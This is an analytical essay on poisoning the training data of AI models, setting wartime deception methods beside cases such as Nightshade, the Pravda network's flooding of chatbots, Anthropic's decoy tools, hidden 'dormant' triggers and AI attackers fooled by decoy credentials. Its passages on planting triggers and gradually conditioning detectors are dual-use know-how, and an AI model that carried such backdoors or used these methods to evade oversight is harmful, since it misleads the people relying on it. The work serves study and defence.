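A large language model needs no labels in the main part of its training, so false traffic can reach it even if no analyst believed it. Developers may also select traffic less strictly, as Israel's Unit 8200 did. They usually use labels or human ratings later, when they train the model for particular tasks, and Graf's results suggest that this stage can remove much of a planted opinion.

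### How defence writers took up the idea

The officials at the 2018 conference mostly worried about ordinary bad data. Todd Myers of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said that even Google did not have enough labelled examples. Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory warned of evasion, in which anyone who knew what data he had used to train a system could find ways to fool the finished system. The reporter, rather than an official, made the article's clearest statement about poisoning, that an enemy could feed a system false data so that it learned the enemy's version of reality.

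The article places this danger in the tradition of wartime deception, but it credits inflatable tanks with making Hitler think the Normandy landing was a feint. The agents were mainly responsible for that. The closest wartime precedent for poisoning is the false reporting on the V-weapons.

Experiments are rare in the military literature, but a Marine Corps master's thesis, *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), includes some. Strom argued that soldiers normally fire at an enemy partly to frighten him into taking cover, and that because this will not work on machines, soldiers will have to learn to deceive them instead. He tried evasion and poisoning on simple programs that sort simulated points into two groups, and proposed a way to compare the strength of the two attacks. Such tests can show how the attacks work, but simulated points are very different from intercepted radio traffic,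 which someone has to collect, translate and believe.

In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military systems, in peacetime if necessary. He thought the surest but riskiest method was to recruit an engineer who worked on the enemy's system. Such an insider would avoid most of the losses in the table above. Conti also suggested introducing small errors gradually, which follows the old rule that people miss a slow change.

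His legal argument rests on Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers covert action, meaning operations to influence conditions abroad in which the government hides its part. The president must formally approve such an operation and Congress must be notified. Conti accepted that the law of armed conflict does not bind these operations in peacetime, but he wanted planners to follow three of its principles anyway:

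- distinction, by corrupting only military systems;
- proportionality, by limiting the harm to civilians;
- necessity, by acting only for a definite military advantage.

Conti acknowledged that China and Russia are developing ways to detect poisoned data and could retaliate against American systems, many of which rely on public, commercial or foreign data. He added that if a corrupted weapon killed civilians, its owner could blame the United States. He also warned against promising that poisoning would "ensure misidentification", since it could only make mistakes more likely. Even so, he expected a gain if the enemy stopped trusting its own software. Weiss had made the same argument about flawed computer chips in the 1980s. Conti offered no experiment or worked case to show how large the gain would be.

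He did not discuss the law on ruses, which is more relevant to false radio traffic in wartime. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, allows ruses such as decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means falsely leading him to believe that the law protects somebody and then betraying that trust. Inventing an army to mislead a model should therefore be lawful, as it was to invent one to mislead a general. Teaching the model that tanks are ambulances, and then attacking from those tanks, would probably be perfidy. But the article was written with human enemies in mind, and it is unclear how it applies if no person sees the model's output before a weapon fires.

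A lawful ruse can still endanger civilians, a problem similar to the one British ministers had faced with the V-1s. False data that hides a column of tanks might also lead the enemy's software to mistake a line of buses for tanks. Conti's answer was to design a hidden trigger to work only in clearly defined military situations. This would limit the danger only if the trigger worked as precisely in the field as it had in tests.

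Hershkovitz's April 2026 primer for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies only reviews others' research. It defines poisoning more broadly, to include corrupting sources that a trained model looks up while answering a question. That is closer to giving an analyst a false document. The collector can stop the harm by removing the document, whereas a model that has learned from false examples may need retraining.

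The primer presents four main cases as real-world poisoning, but some are better evidence than others. In two of them, researchers showed what an attacker could do with altered medical data and with public sources such as Wikipedia. In the third, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay actually taught it to make offensive remarks in 2016, though Microsoft noticed almost at once. The fourth case is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked websites.

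Hershkovitz advised governments to assume that some poisoning will succeed and to record where each item came from and how it entered the system. If a radio network were later exposed as false, a collector could use these records to find every training example that came from it, though the records would not reveal that the network was false.

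## False data for known collectors on the open internet, 2023 to 2026

Artists know that AI companies copy pictures from websites to train image generators. Most artists can't stop posting their work online, because that is how they find customers. Since 2023 some have altered the pictures they post to mislead models trained on them. Website owners and propagandists have also given useless or false material to collectors they knew about, and at least one AI company has prepared to do so. These cases are easier to study than secret operations, because outsiders can examine the methods or test the results.

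### Glaze and Nightshade

Someone can copy an artist's style by further training an existing image generator on about 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes less than 20 minutes on a home computer. The generator converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that represent its content and style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that changes a picture's pixels so that its features resemble those of a different style. People can barely see the change, but a generator trained on the altered pictures learns to imitate the wrong style.

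To calculate the change, Glaze needs an estimate of how the copier's generator computes features. This was fairly easy to make because most copiers used Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. In the researchers' surveys, about 93 per cent of artists rated the protection successful. The figure was above 85 per cent when the researchers themselves tried to defeat Glaze, and 87 per cent when an artist had altered only a quarter of their online pictures.

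Shan, Ding and colleagues' *Nightshade* (2023) describes a second program from the same Chicago laboratory. This one attacks the general model that everybody uses. Suppose an artist wants the model to draw a cat when somebody asks for a dog. The artist takes a real picture of a dog, with an accurate caption, and Nightshade alters the pixels until the features a model extracts from the picture resemble those of a cat. Anyone checking the data still sees a dog labelled "dog". The cruder method of captioning cat pictures "dog" needed 500 to 1,000 pictures. A program that compares captions with pictures caught 89 per cent of those mislabelled pictures but only 47 per cent of Nightshade's.

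With 50 Nightshade pictures in the training data, the models drew the wrong thing 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and with 200 they did so more than 84 per cent of the time. Such small numbers worked partly because three of the four models already existed, and the researchers updated them with only 100,000 new pictures. About 0.1 per cent of the pictures in a large training set have captions that mention dogs, so an update of that size would contain about 100 of them, and 100 poisoned pictures would equal the genuine ones in number.

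Poisoning a model from the start is harder. To poison a subject in the model they trained from scratch, the researchers needed about 2 poisoned pictures for every 100 clean ones of that subject and related subjects. If the same ratio held for the existing models, which had learned each subject from an average of 986,000 such clean pictures, poisoning one subject during their original training would have taken about 20,000 pictures. In the 2025 language-model experiments, 250 documents were enough to teach a trigger that appeared nowhere else, whereas poisoned pictures of dogs have to counteract what the model learns from clean ones.

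Damaging the whole model took a much larger share of the data. Image quality on unrelated subjects became noticeably worse when the researchers poisoned 250 subjects with 100 pictures each, so that 25,000 of the 125,000 pictures, or a fifth, were poisoned.

Artists do not know which websites a company will copy, when it will copy them or which model it will train. The attack still worked 72 to 90 per cent of the time when the researchers prepared 200 pictures with one model and used them against a different one. But they put the pictures straight into the training data of models they controlled, whereas an artist who posts a picture gets no sign that a company has trained on it. The University of Cambridge reported in June 2025 that people had downloaded the two programs almost nine million times, but downloads do not measure damage to a company's model.

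Shan and colleagues argued that Nightshade would be useful even if companies learned to detect it, because a company that threw out every poisoned picture would be keeping the pictures out of training, as the artist wanted. The argument holds only if the company cannot clean the pictures and use them anyway.

### Removing the alterations

Someone who copies a protected picture can keep it until a way to remove the protection turns up, and the artist can no longer change that copy. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) showed that the copier does not have to wait long. They imitated ten artists, first from unprotected pictures and then from pictures protected by Glaze or one of two similar programs, and asked viewers which imitation was better. If the protection had no effect, viewers would choose the imitation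 made from protected pictures half the time.

Against Glaze, viewers chose it about 30 per cent of the time even when the researchers made no attempt to remove the protection and only used a different standard training program from the one Glaze's developers had tested. The original Glaze results implied at most 10 per cent. When the researchers added random noise to the protected pictures and then enlarged them with a program trained to remove noise, the median rose above 40 per cent for all three protection programs.

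The viewers were paid online workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to help expose the weaknesses of these tools. Professional artists might have noticed more differences. Glaze's developers responded with a version that resisted these particular methods, but it could not protect pictures that people had already downloaded.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to defeat protection programs such as Nightshade by using the programs themselves to produce training examples. Anyone can run Nightshade on ordinary pictures to make as many poisoned examples as they like. LightShed learns from these examples what the alteration looks like, then subtracts it from other people's pictures. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), this is possible because the alterations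 are more regular than the pictures they hide in. In tests, LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. Because it also removes the poison, a company could use the pictures instead of throwing them out, which defeats the argument that detection would serve the artist.

LightShed's success is weaker evidence about deceptions whose method is secret, because a secret service would not give the collector a copy of its software. But removing an alteration may not require knowing how it was made. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with instructions such as "Denoise this image". This worked against a range of protections, and more capable generators removed more of the protection. Their user study on artwork tested Mist, a program similar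 to Glaze, so it does not show how well the method works against Nightshade.

All these alterations depend on tiny details that people do not notice, and cleaning a picture can destroy those details while leaving the picture usable for training. Removing a false statement in plain language, however, requires knowing that it is false.

### A maze for web crawlers

Companies gather training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, and some crawlers ignore a site's request not to copy it. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, could block them, but its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then changes methods. Pearson gave a similar reason for leaving known spies at large.

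Cloudflare's alternative is to hide links in a page where human visitors can't see them. A suspected crawler that follows them reaches a series of pages that a language model wrote in advance. These pages look real but have nothing to do with the site, so the crawler wastes time on them.

Cloudflare filled the maze's pages with real scientific facts because it did not want to spread misinformation. A model trained on them would, at most, learn some facts that its developers had not been looking for. The company's documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, updated in August 2026, still gives the maze's purpose as wasting crawlers' resources.

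The maze also gives Cloudflare feedback, which artists lack. A visitor that goes four links deep is almost certainly a program, so Cloudflare records its behaviour and uses it to recognise other crawlers. Cloudflare can see that a crawler fetched the pages, but not whether anybody trained a model on them. The announcement gives no figure for how much effort the maze wasted. In it, Cloudflare also acknowledges that crawlers had begun to look for hidden links, an old kind of trap, and that it would have to make its false pages more convincing.

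### The Pravda network

The Pravda network began in April 2022 and by early 2025 had about 150 websites aimed at 49 countries. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and writes nothing itself. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted 3.6 million articles that the network published in 2024. The group suggested in February 2025 that these articles were probably entering the training data of language models.

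The evidence suggests but does not prove that the network is meant for machines. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan was describing his own hope, which does not show what the people running the network intended.

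Leaked internal documents from a different Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, state the aim more directly. Bloomberg obtained 73 of them, according to *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. They describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 web pages for Germany and imitations of Wikipedia for Armenia. The agency created at least three of the imitation sites before the hosting company blocked them. The documents are good evidence of intent, but they do not show that any chatbot changed its answers.

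NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published the first widely cited test. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of only 5 per cent. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones and for counting some answers as repetitions even though they identified the claims as disinformation.

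Later audits did not settle the matter. They include NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) and one by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

| Audit | What the testers did | Result |
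|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues, tested April 2025 | Put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, for 416 answers | 5% supported false claims; 8% cited the Pravda network |
| NewsGuard, May 2025 | Tested ten chatbots on the network's claims | 24% of answers repeated a claim or gave no response |
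| NPR, tested July 2026 | Put 30 questions on 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots | About three-quarters of answers corrected the story |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian foundation | About one in six supported or strengthened the claims; 52% refuted them |
| GDI, October 2026 | Asked two models about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% of answers on contested claims repeated them |

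The results vary so much largely because the testers chose different questions. GDI looked for subjects that reliable news sources had ignored, while NPR used stories that NewsGuard had already checked. None of the percentages measures how often an ordinary user comes across Russian propaganda, because few users ask such questions. NPR also put the same questions to search engines, and the chatbots challenged the false story more often than the first page of search results did.

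### Training, live search or a lack of other sources

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because its model learned the claim in training, or because it searched the web to answer a question and found a page that made the claim. Errors from live search are easier for the collector to correct. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its search engine's AI summaries had got wrong, the engine stopped producing summaries for them.

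Alyukov and colleagues blamed the false answers on "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce. Nearly all of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network were responses to narrow questions that closely matched its stories. The team argued that if years of flooding the web had changed the models generally, these citations should have appeared across many kinds of question.

This is good evidence about live search, because a link usually leads to a page the chatbot has just found. It is weaker evidence about training, because a model that had learned a claim could repeat it without a link. Only four of the 21 answers that supported false claims used a Pravda link as support, and the study could not identify the source of the other 17. The claims might have come from outside the network, because it republishes what others have written.

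A lack of other sources also does not rule out deliberate deception. A propagandist can choose a subject that nobody else covers, or invent one, so that a search finds only his pages. Wartime deceivers had the same advantage when they controlled every source the enemy could check.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the network in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a list of its pages, which makes them easier for crawlers to find. But 40,000 pages are 0.002 per cent of the roughly 2 billion in a single monthly release, and developers filter the archive before they train on it.

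DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from these pages. The most suitable model it could find, a version of Meta's Llama, had training data only up to December 2023, before the network published most of its material. DFRLab instead tested the model on older propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the article word for word.

- The model reproduced almost all of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times in 2023.
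- It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- It reproduced no articles from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese-linked news sites. Their text appears only after a browser runs a program in the page, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do, so the archive had saved empty pages.

The RT result shows that propaganda can enter a model's training data. The Doppelgänger result suggests that Meta's filters removed those pages, but a model can learn a claim without memorising an article's wording, and the test would not detect that.

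DFRLab thought the Pravda pages would almost certainly bias future models, and it cited the experiment with 250 documents. But propaganda on a well-known subject, unlike a trigger, has to compete with accurate reporting. A few hundred pages might have more effect on a subject that nobody else covers. Such a data void could make a model more vulnerable in training as well as in live search, though none of the audits tested this.

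Some evidence suggests that state control of the media affects models through training. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English. The researchers found similar patterns in other countries with little media freedom, and attributed the difference to governments' control over what people publish in their languages. These governments wanted to influence their own citizens, so the study shows how much a dominant source of text can affect a model, but not that anyone planned to deceive one.

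Propagandists can get feedback more easily than artists or secret services, because anyone can ask a public chatbot a question. But they would not know whether a false answer came from training or live search. Publicity also helps collectors identify sites to exclude. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)*, a paper on a European language model, reports that its developers removed websites that were under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data. They knew of no earlier model that had been filtered for Russian state propaganda in this way. Blocking the network's own sites would not remove copies of its claims on other sites.

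### Decoys against rival AI companies

Collectors also target AI companies. A rival can send a company's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, in March 2026. *Inside Claude Code*, a newsletter article, reported that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the leak.

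The code contained a defence against distillation. alex000kim (2026), a programmer who examined it, found a setting that signals Anthropic's server to add descriptions of fake tools to a request. A tool is something the model can use, such as a file-search program. A rival who trained a model on the recorded exchanges might teach it to use tools that do not exist.

The leaked code proves that Anthropic built the setting, but not that the company deceived anyone with it. LocoreMind's *Security Deep Dive*, an anonymous analysis, reproduces a section in which the setting is off by default and works only if several conditions hold. Anthropic could turn it on remotely, and its servers, whose code did not leak, would create the decoys. The leaked code therefore does not show how often the company used decoys, whether a rival trained on them or what effect they had.

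Such decoys could also provide feedback, as the Midway water report did. If a rival's model tried to use a tool that existed only in Anthropic's decoys, Anthropic would have strong evidence of where the model's training data came from. The leaked code does not show that Anthropic intended this use.

### Evidence from military intelligence

None of these cases involved a military intelligence service as the collector, and the four main cases in Hershkovitz's primer are also civilian. None of them confirms that anyone has planted false material in the training data of a military intelligence system. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful deceiver would keep the method secret and a collector would have little reason to admit it had been deceived.

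Reports of battlefield decoys can't fill this gap by themselves. If a dummy tank fools a drone's recognition software, that is evasion. It becomes poisoning only if the collector saves the drone's picture of the dummy, labels it "tank" and uses it to train the next version of the software. Video of a drone attacking a dummy would show that the decoy had worked once. To show that it had also corrupted a later model, an investigator would need the collector's training records, or tests showing that models trained with and without the picture behaved differently.

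## Which wartime methods work against a model trained on intercepts

There is no confirmed case of a military model learning from planted traffic, so we have to judge the wartime methods by reasoning and laboratory experiments. Planted traffic has to get past the staff who select and label intercepts before it reaches the training process, which fits whatever they give it.

### Build-up material

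GARBO's true reports made German analysts more willing to believe his false ones. A model can learn this kind of trust only if its training data identify the source of each report and let the model compare the report with what happened.

Such a model might be easier to deceive than a person. In the earlier calculation, an analyst who put the chance of British control at 20 per cent could never give an agent's report a likelihood ratio above 5, however good the agent's record. If every source in the training data was honest, training gives a model no reason to allow for enemy control. Without that allowance, the same estimate gives a ratio of 99 after 98 correct reports out of 98, which would raise belief in the agent's next claim from 20 to 96 per cent.

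Language models can learn which sources to trust without anyone designing them to. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on statements about which alias meant whom. Each statement carried one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements it could not check, and it absorbed more from those with the reliable tag. The effect was small but grew with model size.

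In one test, however, the model learned even more from a tag it had never seen, and the researchers could not explain why. Unlike a German officer, who would have been wary of a stranger's report, a model does not start training by discounting unfamiliar sources. A deceiver may therefore need build-up material mainly to persuade the staff to keep a source in the training data.

True material sent to build credibility also helps the enemy more than it did in the war. A true report of a division's position is soon out of date, but a model trained on true radio traffic learns how the deceiver's forces normally behave, and that knowledge may stay useful for years.

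### Agreement between channels

In Fortitude the agents and the radio operators told the same story, and each made the other more believable. A model that combines several kinds of source can be misled in the same way. Suppose it receives three reports that a division has moved, each four times as likely if the division has moved as if it has not. If the model treats the reports as independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and a 20 per cent probability that the division has moved rises to 94 per cent. If one deceiver wrote all three, together they are worth no more than one report, which would raise the probability to 50 per cent. A model can learn to allow for this only from examples of sources that agreed because one party controlled them, and the collector has such examples only if it has exposed earlier deceptions.

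Even if the model learns from radio traffic alone, agents' reports can still affect it, because an analyst who believes the reports will label the matching traffic to fit them. Making the channels agree therefore probably carries over better than any other wartime method.

The channels must also stay consistent over time. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026), a paper on decoy computer systems, argues that a decoy loses credibility if a returning intruder finds it freshly reset. It proposes giving each intruder a separate decoy that persists between visits, much as MI5 kept a long file on each agent.

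A collector might check radio traffic against satellite photographs, but the photographs can be false too. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) warns of a cyber operation that slips generated images into the commercial satellite pictures an opponent uses. The scenario is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that the method works.

### Existing beliefs

Magruder's principle, that it is easier to strengthen a belief than to change it, still applies to the people who label the data. They are likely to give traffic the label the deceiver wants if that label fits what they already expect. *Analytic Abduction* (2026), a paper on analysis shared between people and software, describes an adversary who identifies the wrong explanation a defender is inclined to accept and strengthens the evidence for it. The paper acknowledges that no method of inference can fully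 protect against an adversary who understands the method.

The wartime principle of building on what the enemy already believes is a poor guide to deceiving the model itself. Strengthening a rule the model has already learned may change little, and overturning one takes more staged examples the more evidence supports it. It may be better to plant a signal the model has never seen, like the trigger that Souly and colleagues used, because no earlier evidence contradicts it.

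### Simulated traffic, written and read by machines

Fortitude's operators imitated real patterns of who transmitted, when and how much, because German analysts drew conclusions from those patterns. A model trained on the same patterns could produce the same false conclusions. But it might detect details that people miss, such as identical pauses in two broadcasts of one recording. Simulated traffic may therefore have to be more realistic than it was in 1944.

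Language models could help the deceiver achieve this. *TrafficLLM* (2025) describes one that generates computer-network traffic. Its packets, the small blocks in which networks send data, differed from real ones by an average of 0.0179 on a measure that is zero when two distributions match exactly. The best earlier method averaged 0.0295. Software trained on the generated packets could also classify real traffic.

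These results concern individual packets, whereas an invented army's messages must also fit its supposed movements for months. Shuffling a real army's messages into random order would leave many averages unchanged, but the messages would no longer describe plausible movements. A language model could also write the invented army's routine requests and gossip, but somebody would still have to transmit them from the right places.

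The collector could use a language model to screen its intercepts. The best available evidence on how well this might work comes from experiments in which AI agents try to break into computer systems containing decoys. These experiments test evasion, which means fooling a model that has already been trained, but they are relevant to poisoning because a screening model that accepts false messages would let those messages into the training data.

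In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasted about 90 per cent of its commands on decoys. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 with them. The theft result is weaker than it looks, because even if decoys made no difference, both thefts would fall in the ten trials without them about 6 per cent of the time. The model is also well behind those available now.

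*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) examined how an AI attacker called ARTEX reported the false passwords and keys it found. ARTEX extracted them in 55 of 110 valid runs. It reported them as genuine in 30, questioned them in seven and never recorded them in the other 18. It questioned values because of consistency checks, but it did not always act on the results. In one run it identified a password as a decoy because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file as genuine. British officers made a similar mistake when they excused each of Lauwers's missing security checks separately.

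Researchers offer different reasons why such agents might be easy to deceive. *Optional Traps* (2026) cites the argument that they read and act on whatever text they meet. *Rouxii* (2026) attributes the weakness to biases that language models inherit from people. If the agents are easy to deceive because they act on whatever they read, the collector might gain a good deal by making the model check each message against others before accepting it. If the cause is inherited bias, stories designed to fool analysts should often fool a screening model too.

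### Deliberately weak encoding

Soviet operators deliberately encoded some messages badly because the Germans would trust information they had worked to obtain. A model doesn't give a message more weight because it took work to decode, but the staff who select the training data might, so this method can work only on them.

Weak encoding could also help the deceiver by getting more messages into the training data. In the earlier invented example, the collector heard 600 of 1,000 false messages, could read 300 and trained on 20. If weak encoding let it read all 600 and nothing else changed, it would train on 40. The deceiver could then get 250 messages into the training data by sending 6,250 instead of 12,500. Weak encoding makes no difference if the model learns only from call signs, times and message lengths. It can also backfire if the collector records which code carried each message, because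 the model may learn that messages in the weak code are unreliable.

### Conditioning

Egypt's repeated alerts in 1973 made the next one less alarming to Israel. False alerts would work on a model by changing the proportions in its training data, like the staged bursts from a port in the earlier example. Suppose a model's training data contains 20 surges in radio traffic, and an attack followed 18 of them. If the deceiver then stages 40 surges without attacking, and these are added to the data, the share of surges followed by an attack falls from 90 percent to 30 percent.

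| Training data | Surges | Followed by an attack | Estimated chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine surges only | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Genuine surges and all 40 staged ones | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| The same, after the collector discards 30 staged surges | 30 | 18 | 60% |

In the last row, the collector checks each surge against satellite images and discards 30 of the 40 staged ones because the images show no troops gathering. The deceiver fails if the collector's alarm goes off when the estimate is above 50 per cent. At that rate of discards, he would have to stage 64 surges to bring the estimate down to that level.

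Those 64 surges would occupy radio operators for months, and realistic ones might need troops and vehicles as well. The deceiver would also give the collector examples of fake surges. If the staff label the 30 exposed surges "simulation" instead of discarding them, they can train a second model to recognise fakes. If that model finds eight of the ten staged surges the staff had missed, the estimate recovers to 18 in 22, or about 82 per cent.

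Conditioning could also keep working after it has succeeded once. An Israeli officer who had lived through October 1973 would not have dismissed the next Egyptian exercise, but a model that only counts cases would add one attack to its record and raise its estimate of the chance of an attack from 18 in 60 (30 per cent) to 19 in 61 (31 per cent). The collector would have to notice the failure and correct the training data.

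Researchers have conditioned software that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes a "Boiling Frog" attack that adds false traffic gradually, which greatly reduced the amount needed and made the attack only moderately longer. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) found that three kinds of poisoning substantially increased an attacker's chance of evading this type of detector, and they developed a defence.

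Later detectors proved harder to condition. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) assumed an attacker who knew everything about an industrial plant's detector, including when it would retrain. The attacker could falsify sensor readings, but the detector retrained only on readings that had not set off an alarm. Poisoning worked for a limited range of attacks on artificial data, but the detector resisted it for all ten relevant attacks in a widely used set of plant data. One likely reason is that a plant's readings depend on one another, so a false water level may not match the pump and valve readings. An army's messages, movements and supplies also depend on one another, so conditioning should be harder if the collector trains on all of them together.

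Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots. Steady drift below a sharp threshold set off no alarm. Drift that rose and fell regularly went undetected at every strength tested, which seems encouraging for a deceiver who repeats exercises. But at the same setting, the steady drift grew to 700 times the peak size of the regular drift, which may explain much of the difference. The models also weren't learning from the corrupted readings, so the experiment doesn't test whether conditioning can change what a detector misses.

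### One decisive lie

GARBO's message of 9 June 1944 could influence Hitler within a day. A model can't learn from a message that arrives after its last training run. Even if the collector retrains the model in time, one new example changes little when the model learns from many. Saving a source for one decisive lie is therefore a poor way to poison a model, though it can still deceive the analysts and commanders who use the model.

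The closest equivalent is a hidden trigger that the deceiver plants early and keeps for a crisis, which Hershkovitz calls dormant poisoning. In the earlier calculation, a trusted agent held back for a large opportunity was worth about 10.5 points. If a trigger has only a 50 per cent chance of having entered the model, and the collector has a 20 per cent chance each month of replacing the model with one that lacks it, the trigger is worth 0.5 × 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 3.6 points.

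Even 3.6 is too high, because the deceiver can't check whether the trigger still works. MI5, by contrast, could often check whether the Germans still trusted an agent. A deceiver who sends a fleet to sea relying on a trigger that has disappeared could lose the fleet.

### Games against an opponent who learns

Game theorists have studied how to mislead an opponent who learns from one's behaviour. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, give an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 point if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 points at A but only 1 at B. The defender's best plan is to guard A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent. The attacker then expects 0.75 points at either target, and the defender loses an average of 0.25 points from an attack on A.

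A defender who does not know the attacker's preferences can learn them by trying different plans and watching the response. But an attacker who behaves as if A were worth only 1 point teaches the defender to guard both targets equally. When the attacker then attacks A, it gains 1.5 points on average and the defender loses 0.5. The defender could have chosen that plan without learning anything. Gan and colleagues proved that this happens generally in such games, because the attacker can always do best by teaching the defender the cautious plan it would have chosen without knowing the attacker's preferences.

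Under the proposed remedy, the defender decides in advance how it will use what it learns. If it learns that it should guard each target half the time, it can instead guard B 49 per cent of the time. An attacker who is pretending to value the targets equally must then attack B to keep up the pretence, and he gains 0.51 points instead of the 0.75 he could get by behaving honestly. This works only if he keeps pretending. A wartime deceiver can stop for the one attack that matters, as the Allies did in Normandy.

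Finding a good lie seems to be easier than finding a good defence. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studied games in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds, and found that the best defence against a deceptive opponent is generally too hard to compute. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) showed that the deceiver can efficiently compute the best preferences to fake, even when the game has several moves.

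*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest formal treatment of conditioning. It describes a learner that counts an opponent's past actions and chooses the response that would have done best against them. In one game, the learner wins by matching the opponent's choice between two options, and it also has a safe third choice. The deceiver alternates between the two options. Whenever one option is ahead in the count, the learner picks it and the deceiver plays the other, so the deceiver wins about every second round. A learner that tracked the order of the actions could detect the pattern at once.

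In other games deception gains nothing, because one response is best for the learner whatever the opponent does. A collector can use this by taking precautions that are worthwhile even without a warning, such as keeping a permanent guard on an important port. In random games, Ahmadi and colleagues found that deception helped the deceiver much more when one side's gain was the other's loss, as it often is in war.

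They also studied learners with short memories, such as a model that a collector trains only on recent data. Training this way helps the model keep up with the enemy's changing habits, but it also makes the model easier to condition. If the model in the earlier example learned only from the latest 30 surges, the 40 staged ones would push every genuine surge out of its training data.

Manipulation has disadvantages for the deceiver too. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a player who can depart only so far in total from the behaviour that suits him best at the time. Beyond a small minimum, the harm he can do to a learner using the best method grows roughly in proportion to that limit. But what he falsifies depends on what he is hiding, so the manipulation can reveal some of it. It can also help a learner whose method is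 already biased in the opposite direction. If a collector's model counts ten divisions too many, a deceiver who hides five makes its estimate more accurate.

### The loss of feedback

Poisoning a model differs most from deceiving a person in that the deceiver usually can't see whether it worked. In his foreword to Masterman's book, Pearson wrote that the test of any deception plan was how the enemy received it, as shown by intercepted messages. Britain could run that test because it read the Abwehr's radio messages. But a collector can store a message, label it, use it in training and later replace the model without sending anything the deceiver could intercept.

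After staging 40 surges, the deceiver might test whether the conditioning worked by staging another and seeing whether the enemy raises its alert. He might start by putting the chance that it worked at 30 per cent, and expect the enemy to ignore the new surge 90 per cent of the time if it did and 50 per cent of the time if it did not. One ignored surge would then raise his estimate only to about 44 per cent. Three would raise it to about 71 per cent if each were an independent test, but they probably would not be, since the same satellite photographs or the same tired commander could explain all three.

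A deceiver who tested false traffic on his own model would not learn whether the collector had kept the traffic. A spy inside the collector's service could report what happened to it, but might do better to alter the training data directly.

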